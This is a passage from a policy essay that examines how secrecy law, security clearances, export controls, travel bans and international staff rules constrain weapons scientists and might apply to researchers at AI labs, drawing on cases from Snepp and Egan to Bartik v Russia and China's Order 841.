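Frank Snepp, a CIA officer, agreed to such a review in 1968. He left the agency in 1976 and published *Decent Interval*, a book about its work in Vietnam, where he had served, without submitting it. The government conceded for the purposes of its lawsuit that the book revealed nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a Supreme Court majority still ordered him to hand over all his profits, including about $60,000 in advances he had already received. He also had to submit his future writing for review.

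The majority held that Snepp had broken his duty by skipping the review, whatever the book contained. A former officer might not recognise a harmful detail, and the CIA's director testified that sources had stopped working with the agency because of books like his. Taking the profits also spared the government from proving the damage in open court, where it might have had to reveal more secrets.

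Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that neither a statute nor the contract authorised this penalty. He compared Snepp's promise to a noncompete, which courts enforce only if it is reasonable. The majority replied in a footnote that the law protecting competition "simply has no bearing" on a CIA contract of this kind, so the government did not have to meet the test that a private employer would face. But the case gives little support to a government noncompete, because Snepp had promised to submit his writing for review, not to avoid working for any employer.

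Seizing royalties would also do little against an AI researcher who took secrets to a rival lab. She could explain a classified technique in a private meeting without publishing anything, and earn only the salary she would have had anyway. The threat does not work on everyone who does publish, either. In 2020 a federal court awarded the government more than $5 million that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor then living in Russia, had earned from his memoir and speeches.

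The criminal penalties are heavier. Under the Atomic Energy Act, someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if they only had reason to believe the disclosure would have either effect. If prosecutors can prove neither intent nor reason to believe, a current or former employee who knowingly reveals Restricted Data to an unauthorised person faces a fine of up to $12,500 under the Act. Prosecutors may also be able to use the Espionage Act, which allows up to ten years in prison for disclosing defence information.

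These duties do not weaken with time. The physicist Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni left Los Alamos in 1988. Twenty years later he offered to help Venezuela develop nuclear weapons, in dealings with an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. He pleaded guilty to offences that included communicating Restricted Data, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

### Refusal and revocation

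Courts do very little to help someone who loses a clearance. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of his convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and his past drinking. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him.

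In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees could check whether a job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but not whether the Navy had judged the employee correctly. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance." Officials are predicting what people might do under pressure, and they may refuse them clearances for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country.

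Government lawyers have since cited *Egan* as proof of sweeping presidential power over secrets. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argued that they read too much into a case about what one statute meant. The Court wrote in *Egan* that courts defer to the executive unless Congress has provided otherwise, so Congress could give cleared researchers a full appeal. For now, staff at the weapons laboratories can get a hearing inside the Energy Department, but a court is unlikely to reconsider the result.

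Revoking a researcher's clearance can end their career in classified work but still leave them able to work elsewhere. In 1954 the US government revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, largely because of his past Communist associations and his conduct towards security officers. He could no longer advise the government on nuclear weapons, but he stayed on as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The threat of revocation puts the most pressure on people who want to stay in classified work and the least on those who have already decided to leave.

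### Britain's Official Secrets Acts

Britain relies more on criminal law than on contracts. The Official Secrets Act applies whether or not a person signs anything, although people speak of "signing" it. Under the 1989 Act, current and former intelligence officers commit a crime if they disclose anything about their intelligence work without permission, even if the disclosure does no harm. For other officials and government contractors, who would include most weapons scientists, prosecutors generally have to show that the disclosure was damaging. The maximum sentence under the Act was set at two years. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that a defendant cannot argue that the disclosure was in the public interest.

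British judges have also taken an author's profits. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords let the government claim about £90,000 that a publisher still owed George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union. Blake had published his memoirs without permission, although the information in them was no longer secret.

The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt with spying. It also made it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. A Google DeepMind researcher who gave an unclassified training recipe to a foreign government could therefore be prosecuted, but the offence would not cover her if she only took the recipe to OpenAI.

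### Los Alamos

Physicists tried to keep nuclear secrets before any law required it. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay urging AI companies to guard their methods better, recounts a 1939 meeting at which Leo Szilard and his colleagues tried to persuade Niels Bohr that they should continue fission research but stop publishing the results. That spring, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published theirs anyway. American journals were holding back fission papers by 1940, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

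General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, divided it into compartments so that people knew only what their own jobs required. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to allow more openness at Los Alamos, where scientists with a white badge could discuss the whole problem and attend a weekly colloquium. In exchange, the laboratory was closed off from the outside. Censors read the mail, staff could not tell their relatives where they lived, and letters to them went to a post office box in Santa Fe.

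Censorship and fences did not stop people who already had access from passing on secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Britain had vetted him, and the Americans accepted its word. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, also passed information to the Soviets. Stricter compartments would have limited what Fuchs knew, but they might also have slowed the redesign of the plutonium bomb in 1944, when the scientists found that their first design would not work.

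Joseph Rotblat's departure showed that even the Manhattan Project could not make a civilian scientist stay. Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, had joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave. By his own later account, security officers had a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and he showed that its central claims were false. They let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. He told them instead that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, and he left on Christmas Eve.

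Rotblat returned to Liverpool and later moved into medical physics. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for his work against nuclear weapons. He was probably the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds before the bomb was finished. Secrecy rules prevented him from starting an argument among those who stayed, and this may have mattered more to the project than losing one physicist. The soldiers assigned to the laboratory, including Hall, could not have resigned as Rotblat did.

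### Why cleared scientists stay

A clearance can make leaving less attractive, though it does not forbid anyone to leave. A weapons designer may have spent ten years on work she cannot describe at a job interview, and her best papers may be classified. Some of her skills, such as predicting how plutonium behaves in an explosion, are of no use to civilian employers. The clearance can also raise her pay, because a contractor can put someone who already holds one to work immediately. But any employer with classified work will pay for it, so it helps keep her in classified work but not at a particular laboratory.

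These pressures would be weaker in AI. A rival lab would know roughly what a researcher at a secret AI project had been doing and would want to hire her for that experience. Knowing how to train large models is as useful to a company as to a government, whereas no company makes warheads for the open market. The extra pay for a clearance would also be tiny compared with the roughly $125 million that Meta first offered Matt Deitke.

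### Delay, nationality and publication

The clearance process also keeps people out of secret work while they wait. ClearanceJobs (2018) reported that in early 2018, Energy Department contractors waited 385 days for a Top Secret clearance, 344 of them for the investigation, and 177 days for a Secret clearance. These figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases, so some people waited longer. The Top Secret wait delays a researcher's start on secret work about as long as a one-year noncompete would delay her start at a rival.

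Waiting times were falling by 2022, according to ClearanceJobs, and AI may shorten them further. An official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That could remove a lot of paperwork, but it does not mean that an applicant can get a Q clearance within hours.

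The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that most American experts in AI security work outside the government, and that existing hiring and clearance procedures would be too slow to bring them in during a national security crisis. To get their help, the government would have to clear many of them before the crisis began.

Citizenship is a harder barrier because waiting longer does not remove it. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A citizens-only rule would exclude fewer than that, because some of these people have become citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. Sandia accepts both naturalised and dual citizens, but a naturalised citizen with parents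 in China could still fail the background check because of them. Just Security also cites a finding that 38% of researchers with papers at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

Limits on publication discourage other researchers, who build their reputations through papers. A classified project might prevent them from publishing for decades, whereas Google DeepMind's embargo lasts six months.

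### Vetting staff at AI companies

AI companies already borrow some methods from intelligence agencies. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that labs were recruiting from American intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies. In October, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI had led researchers to call for tighter limits on what employees can access.

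Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for AI methods. A lab could reach the third with measures familiar to large companies, such as a programme to detect disloyal or careless staff. The top two levels would require vetting to government standards, isolated buildings, and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and a lab might need the government's help to reach them. Protecting methods would probably hinder research more than protecting a finished model, because a lab can lock a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) on a few servers, but researchers routinely discuss methods in meetings.

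The US government briefly imposed a much cruder control in June 2026. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American labs from using frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

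Just Security proposes vetting people according to the damage they could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about their travel, business ties and contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face the strictest checks, modelled on those for a government clearance.

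A graded system is more sensible than a ban based on nationality. Fuchs had become a British subject before he reached Los Alamos, and Hall was born in New York, so a citizenship test would not have stopped either of them. But background checks did not stop them either, and a graded system would still depend on someone noticing that a trusted employee had changed her mind.

California law complicates the plan. When an employer there hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, the candidate generally has a right to a copy of the report, which could alert an actual spy. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation. A researcher might then lose a role at a private company over evidence she cannot see, with even less chance to respond than Egan had.

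Vetting would not solve the problem for everyone. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to her country, and Chinese nationals have no exception comparable to those for citizens of partner countries. A lab has to apply for a licence for each Chinese employee and keep her off the controlled work while it waits. The government's policy is to refuse such licences for military technical data, so a Chinese researcher could probably train models but not test whether they help people build weapons.

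### Could an AI method be a nuclear secret?

If AI methods counted as Restricted Data, the government could keep them secret without owning them or negotiating a contract. They are very unlikely to count, because the definition covers information about atomic weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy, and a better way to train a language model concerns none of these. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials must also presume that mathematics and basic science are unclassified, and consider whether experts already know the information. Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, for example, so a later order could not make it secret again.

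The Energy Department can classify nuclear information even if a company discovered it with its own money. Only the secretary or deputy secretary can make that decision, which must be in writing, and the department must announce it publicly. The department used this power in 2001 to classify an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers. It could do the same to an AI system that a private lab built specifically to design warheads.

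A general-purpose model might also produce nuclear secrets. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb could be Restricted Data even if the chatbot had pieced them together from public sources. If users could extract such information from a model's published weights, the weights themselves might be secret. A company can filter the answers of a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

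Zhang and Henderson's main precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland. Morland had used interviews and public sources to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government argued that the danger came from putting the ideas together. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that an AI developer would be liable on similar reasoning. That seems too confident, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the order was constitutional. Prosecutors would also still have to prove what the developer intended or had reason to believe.

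Even a successful prosecution would protect only the bomb design, not the method for training the model. Ordinary classification would not cover a training method that a private lab had developed independently, because it applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has paid someone to produce. The Invention Secrecy Act lets officials suppress a private invention, but only when the inventor applies for a patent, and a lab that wants to keep its method secret need not apply. A government could classify the methods that its own AI project developed, but not what the project's researchers had learned at OpenAI before they joined.

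Cryptography may be the first test of whether the United States will try to go further. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, was considering rules for AI companies that would require clearances for people doing sensitive AI-assisted cryptography research and let the agency see important findings first. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such work at the NSA's request. It was unclear whether the proposals would become binding or who would enforce them.

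The government has rarely required clearances for theoretical science, and its attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s failed. Sam Altman said that the government was right to decide who sees this research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian objected that foreign companies would do the research instead, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own discoveries. These researchers would still remember their discoveries and could return to their home countries.

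## State limits on where experts may work and travel

Someone who resigns from a weapons laboratory must keep its secrets but can mostly choose where to live and whom to work for. Some governments also restrict where experts may work or travel. The United States requires its citizens to get a licence before helping certain foreign industries, and it bans some former intelligence staff from working for foreign governments. Taiwan requires some technical staff to get permission before visiting China, and China has barred the founders of an AI company from leaving the country.

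| Rule and legal basis | Who it covers | How long it lasts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule (Export Administration Regulations) | US citizens, permanent residents and refugees anywhere, and anyone in the United States | As long as the person keeps that status | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| US nuclear assistance rule (Atomic Energy Act) | Anyone under US jurisdiction | No end date | Up to 10 years in prison, or life if the person meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation |
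| US limit on former intelligence staff (National Security Act) | People whose posts gave access to sensitive sources or methods | 30 months, or for good in the case of China, Russia and a few other states | Up to 5 years in prison |
| South Korea's strategic industries law | Experts whom the government designates at their employer's request | The period in the expert's contract | Damages or an injunction, and at least 5 years in prison for leaking the technology abroad |
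| Taiwan's law on relations with mainland China | Staff on government-funded work in "core key technologies" | While employed and for three years afterwards | A fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $65,000 to $320,000) |
| China's exit rules (State Council Order 841) | Citizens who break technology export rules | No fixed term | The exit ban is itself the penalty, on top of any for the original offence |

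### Licences to help a foreign industry

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced that "US persons" needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China. Most export controls apply to goods or technology with some connection to the United States, but this one depends on who is doing the work. It can therefore cover an American engineer in Shanghai who repairs a Japanese machine that has no connection to the United States.

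The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *US Drops New Export Controls*, warned that the controls would make it "very difficult, if not impossible" for US persons to do engineering research for Chinese chip companies. The rule has since become more precise. The version in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, applies to people who deliver or service equipment or technology for an advanced Chinese chip factory, or who authorise its shipment. Someone who only prepares the invoices does not need a licence.

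The rule also exempts Americans who work for a company based in the United States or a listed partner country, unless a Chinese company owns most of it. An American could therefore service a machine in a Chinese factory as an employee of the Dutch toolmaker ASML, but would need a licence to do the same job for a Chinese firm, and officials review such applications with a presumption of refusal.

An expert who lives outside the United States can escape the rule by giving up US citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder and chairman of the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC, had done so by 2025, according to the company's annual report.

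Training AI models is not on the list of activities. An American could join DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, without a licence under this rule, though she might break other export rules if she brought controlled technology with her. The same regulation requires a licence for any "employment you know may assist" China's military intelligence services, which would include knowingly working on a model for them, and officials again presume they will refuse.

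Nuclear experts have faced a similar limit since 1954. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone under US jurisdiction to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad, even indirectly, without permission from the Energy Department. The department's rules, known as Part 810, cover training, consulting and "working knowledge" as well as documents, so they apply to tacit knowledge, which trade secret law mostly does not cover. They exempt public information and basic research.

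Since 2015, according to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference*, the rules have listed countries to which Americans may transfer less sensitive nuclear technology under a general permission, without having to apply. An engineer can help with an ordinary power reactor in one of those countries, but needs specific approval to work on uranium enrichment anywhere. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2023) set out how it can impose civil fines, a power that Congress had clarified in 2018. Before then, the department depended largely on criminal prosecution, which is slow and needs strong evidence.

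Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer, recruited other experts in the United States to advise a Chinese state power company. None of them had permission to do this work. Prosecutors had evidence of Ho's contracts, payments and travel bookings. He pleaded guilty, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. A researcher who gave a former colleague abroad an hour's advice on a video call would leave much less evidence.

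### Bans on working for foreign governments and rivals

In 2019 Reuters revealed that former staff of the US National Security Agency had helped the United Arab Emirates hack the phones of dissidents, journalists and rival leaders. No law specifically banned them from taking such jobs. In 2021 three of them agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle charges under hacking and export control laws, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case if the men kept to the terms.

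In 2022, Congress restricted the work people may do after leaving sensitive intelligence posts. For 30 months, they may not do security, intelligence or military work for a foreign government, or for a company that such a government controls or largely finances. For a few governments, including those of China, Russia and Iran, the ban is permanent. Officials can grant waivers.

This ban resembles a noncompete, except that breaking it can lead to prison. Frank Snepp's case left it doubtful that the government could impose a noncompete through an employment contract, but a statute does not have to pass the reasonableness test for contracts. The ban is still fairly narrow, since a former intelligence researcher could join OpenAI or a privately owned lab in Paris the day after leaving. If Congress extended the same ban to people who had worked on a secret AI project, they could still join most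 of the companies that would want to hire them.

South Korea's limits reach further into private industry, where companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix have lost engineers to foreign chipmakers. Under a law in force since August 2022, an employer that holds a designated strategic technology can ask the government to name key staff as experts. The employer can then sign contracts with them that restrict moves to foreign competitors for a set time. If it fears a leak, it can also ask the industry ministry for an expert's border records, which would show frequent trips to China, for example.

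The limit on an expert's next job is still a contract, so a Korean judge can refuse to enforce it if it is unreasonable. A case about an ordinary noncompete shows how much such a limit might achieve. A memory chip designer at SK Hynix promised not to work for a competitor for two years after leaving. He left in July 2022 and became an executive at the American company Micron. SK Hynix asked a court in Seoul to intervene about a year after he left, and in early 2024 the court ordered him to stop working there, with a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed. By then, the promise had only five months left to run.

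### Taiwan's approval rule

Since a 2022 change in the law, Taiwan has required people who do government-funded work on core key technologies to get approval from an official committee before they visit mainland China. The list of technologies covers fields such as advanced chipmaking and defence. The rule applies for three years after someone leaves the job, although the agency that funded the work can change that period.

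An engineer must apply for approval to visit Shanghai, even for a weekend, but not to visit Tokyo or San Francisco. The rule also depends on public funding, so an engineer at a private company whose project received none needs no approval, even if she knows more valuable secrets than a colleague at a state research institute.

The fine might deter an engineer on an ordinary salary, but a Chinese employer that wanted a particular expert could easily pay it. The travel rule mainly lets officials find out who is going and ask why. For serious cases, Taiwan relies on the threat of prison. Under its National Security Act, anyone who steals a core key technology for China or another foreign power faces five to twelve years in prison.

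### China: from advice to exit bans

China's controls on AI researchers have tightened quickly since early 2025, although most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources who spoke to a few newspapers and news agencies. The first reports described only advice. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and there was no official ban.

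In May 2026, Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba needed official approval before going abroad. China had long required this of senior managers at state companies and some academics, but applying it to private AI companies was new. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* described top researchers handing their passports to their employers, a practice that had begun at DeepSeek. It was unclear whether officials decided who needed approval by seniority or by the work people did.

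The best-documented case is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that the company moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025 and that Meta announced it was buying the company that December. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. According to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. In April the government ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion purchase.

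The founders had already moved abroad, and the government could hold them only because they came back for the meeting. Other Chinese founders living abroad may decide not to return for similar meetings.

#### What Order 841 allows

On 31 July 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, published new border rules (Order 841), which took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text with an English translation. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other national authorities may bar citizens from leaving the country who have violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

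The article sets no term for bans in technology cases, though it sets terms of six months to three years for some other kinds of misconduct, such as crimes abroad that harm national security. Article 6 requires officials to tell the person in writing why they have barred her and how she can challenge the decision. They may skip this if telling her could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might learn of the ban from a border officer at the airport.

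Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that officials cannot use the article against someone merely because of her job or employer; she must have broken a rule. On this reading, an AI researcher who has only applied for a job at OpenAI would seem safe. But they also advise companies to check whether remote access or even conversation could count as transferring controlled technology, and to review the position of staff who plan to join a foreign competitor. If explaining a training method to a foreign colleague can break the export rules, a researcher may struggle to tell whether she has broken them.

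The authorities did not need Order 841 to stop the Manus founders from leaving because, as Song and Guan point out, the exit and entry law in force since 2013 already allowed exit restrictions. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that advises companies on trade controls, thought the order gave such bans a clearer legal basis.

China's investment and export rules also limit what technology may be shared abroad. Regulations on foreign investment, in force since July, ban companies from transferring restricted technology indirectly by posting technical staff abroad or training people there, investingLive (2026) reported. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need approval. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* translates the 2023 version. In October 2026 two ministries published a draft that would put 23 AI technologies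 under these controls, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more. If the ministries adopt it, many more AI researchers will have knowledge that could be illegal to share abroad.

China's internet regulator has tried to reassure ordinary travellers by saying that the new rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But the political scientist Chong Ja Ian told the French agency AFP that officials could define the offences vaguely and change them easily, and that outsiders would learn how far the rules go only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China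 imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

#### Approval for families

Two weeks after Order 841 took effect, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies now also needed permission even for short trips abroad, according to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026). The requirement is not a general ban, and Bloomberg's sources did not know whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction. InternetUA (2026), summarising the same report, wrote that the government planned to add more people to its list over time.

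These restrictions are hard to explain by Order 841, since Article 4 requires a violation and has no provision on relatives. The approval system seems to work through instructions to companies and individuals. This makes it hard to challenge, because a researcher whose employer holds her passport may have no official decision to appeal.

The restrictions may also push people to leave sooner. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. A doctoral student who expects to lose her passport once she becomes important has a good reason to take her first job in California. Noncompetes also led inventors to leave Michigan, although they could still do so after the law changed. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma of the think tank Carnegie China as saying that "carrots are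 more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

### Gernot Zippe and the Soviet quarantine

The Soviet Union took the harsher step of putting scientists it had captured in the Second World War to work. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who had served in the German air force, was a prisoner of war when the Soviets assigned him to uranium enrichment. At Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, he joined a group led by the German physicist Max Steenbeck that developed a gas centrifuge far simpler than earlier designs.

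The Soviets did not let the group go home when its work ended. They reportedly moved Zippe and others to Kyiv and kept them there for about two years on unclassified work, so that their knowledge would be out of date when they left. Zippe returned to the West in 1956 without notes or drawings.

At a conference in Amsterdam the next year, Zippe realised that Western centrifuge research was well behind what he had done in the Soviet Union. From 1958 to 1960 he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia, with US government funding. His reports on the work were not secret at first. In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify centrifuge research. American officials wanted Zippe to stay and continue in secret, but he went back to Europe. His design became the basis of the machines at Urenco, the European enrichment company from which A. Q.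 Khan later took centrifuge plans to Pakistan.

The quarantine failed because Zippe's knowledge was still ahead of anything in the West two years after he stopped working on centrifuges, and the machine was simple enough for him to build another from memory.

A quarantine might work better in AI, where knowledge goes out of date faster, but a simple idea that rivals had missed could still be valuable after two years, as Zippe's was. The Soviets could quarantine Zippe only because he was their prisoner, and no modern democracy could lawfully hold an engineer in another city for two years because of what she knew.

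### The right to leave a country

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty with more than 170 member states, says that everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own". Any restriction on this right must be set out in law, be necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others, and be consistent with the other rights in the treaty.

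State secrets are a matter of national security, but a travel ban to protect them may still be unnecessary. In 1999, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, took the view that a state breaks the treaty if it stops someone from leaving the country merely because she holds state secrets.

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in two cases against Russia, under a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights that also protects the right to leave. Dmitri Bartik had worked for a state rocket design bureau and had agreed in writing to limits on foreign travel. After he resigned in 1996, he asked for a passport to visit his sick father in Germany. Officials refused, and the restriction was to last until 2001.

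In *Bartik v Russia* (2006), the court found the ban disproportionate. It accepted that protecting national security was a legitimate aim, but did not see how stopping private trips served it, since Bartik could have passed on what he knew in many ways without going abroad or even meeting anyone. The judges thought such bans might have made sense in the Soviet period, when the state also controlled letters and contact with foreigners, but made much less sense once those controls had ended. When Russia joined the Council of Europe in 1996, it had also promised to end these restrictions.

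Russia did not change its law. In *Soltysyak v Russia* (2011), the court ruled for a former officer who had served at the Baikonur space launch site and could not travel abroad for five years after his discharge in 2004. It found that the government still had not shown how a ban on all private foreign travel protected national security.

Neither ruling binds most of the countries with frontier labs. The United States and China are not parties to the European Convention, and Russia stopped being one in 2022. Britain is a party but has never ratified the protocol on the right to leave, so a Google DeepMind researcher could not rely on *Bartik* directly. Britain and the United States have ratified the UN treaty, though their courts do not apply it directly. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

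American judges have distinguished between travel restrictions on groups and those on individuals. In *Aptheker v Secretary of State* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down a law that denied passports to all members of Communist organisations, because the law applied regardless of what a member knew or why she was travelling. But in *Haig v Agee* (1981), the Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was travelling abroad to expose the agency's officers and sources.

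### Testing an AI travel ban

Suppose a country bound by the European protocol bars everyone who knows a frontier lab's training recipe from going abroad for two years after resigning. One of them asks to visit her father in Canada for a week, and officials refuse.

She would probably win. Her case is very close to Bartik's, and the government's position is weaker than Russia's was in one respect. She could send the recipe to a rival in an encrypted message before leaving, so keeping her at home for a week would protect almost nothing. The ban also applies to everyone who knows the recipe, even those not suspected of planning to share it.

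The government would have a stronger argument if it focused on her know-how. She could send a rival a list of settings in a message, but the rival might need her in the office for months to benefit from her judgment. The court did not have to consider this in *Bartik*, which concerned private visits. The government could add that it had to act before she left, because a domestic court order would be very hard to enforce once she had settled in another country.

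Even so, a ban on all travel goes much further than this argument requires. The government could let her visit her father and only forbid her from working for a foreign lab, as the United States does with former intelligence staff. She could break that rule by staying abroad, but so could anyone who goes on holiday. A travel ban also would not stop her from advising a foreign lab by video from home.

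A ban would have a much better chance if it applied to one person for a few months, rested on evidence that she had copied files or agreed to bring secrets to a foreign employer, and could be reviewed by a judge. Many countries place similar limits on criminal suspects, who may have to surrender their passports. Such a ban would do little about the more common case of a researcher who has taken nothing and wants a better job abroad.

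China's approval system would fare worst under the European court's reasoning. It restricts people because of their importance, the restrictions last for an unknown period, and there may be no formal decision for a court to review. The restrictions on families would be the hardest to defend. A researcher's children do not have her technical knowledge, so keeping them in China does not directly protect any secrets. The most likely purpose is to ensure that she returns.

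## How international organisations bind their staff

International organisations, which states create by treaty, have no police, border officers or criminal courts, so unlike governments they cannot threaten a researcher with prison or stop her at the airport. But they are unusually free as employers, because national employment law mostly does not apply to their staff. California's ban on noncompetes, or any ban that Britain passes, might therefore not cover those staff.

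### Staff rules in place of national law

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has sites in both Switzerland and France. Its *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007) define the laboratory's legal relationship with its employees, from working hours and leave to dismissal, in place of ordinary Swiss or French employment law. The CERN Council, where the member states are represented, adopts the main rules, and its finance committee adopts the detailed regulations.

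CERN also has immunity, so national courts cannot hear most claims against it unless it agrees. Without immunity, a host country could use its courts to control a body that belongs to all the members, and two CERN engineers might have different rights because one had an office in Switzerland and the other in France.

Staff who cannot sue in a national court need another way to challenge their employer's decisions. ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France for seven members, including the European Union, the United States and China. Under the staff regulations of the ITER Organization (2012), an employee has two months to ask the director general to reconsider a decision, and the director general has 30 days to reply. The employee can also ask for a mediator, whose conclusions are not binding. After that, the employee can take the complaint to the Administrative Tribunal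 of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, which hears complaints from the staff of about sixty organisations, including CERN.

Some national law applies inside international organisations. The ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations* lists subjects on which ITER must follow French law, such as nuclear safety and occupational health, but the list does not include employment contracts.

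Courts accept immunity more readily when staff have another way to bring their claims. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), two programmers supplied by a British firm to the European Space Agency in Darmstadt claimed that German law had made them the agency's employees. German courts refused to hear the claim because of the agency's immunity. The European Court of Human Rights held that this did not violate their right to a court, mainly because they could have gone to the agency's own appeals board. A Belgian court later denied immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because it thought the organisation's staff appeals body was not independent enough.

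The ILO tribunal has ruled against organisations that gave in to powerful members. In 1955 it decided in favour of Peter Duberg, an American whose contract UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had declined to renew after he refused to answer questions from a US loyalty board. In 2003 it held that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had unlawfully dismissed its first director general, José Bustani, whom the United States had campaigned to remove. The tribunal awarded him damages, but by then a successor had taken over his job.

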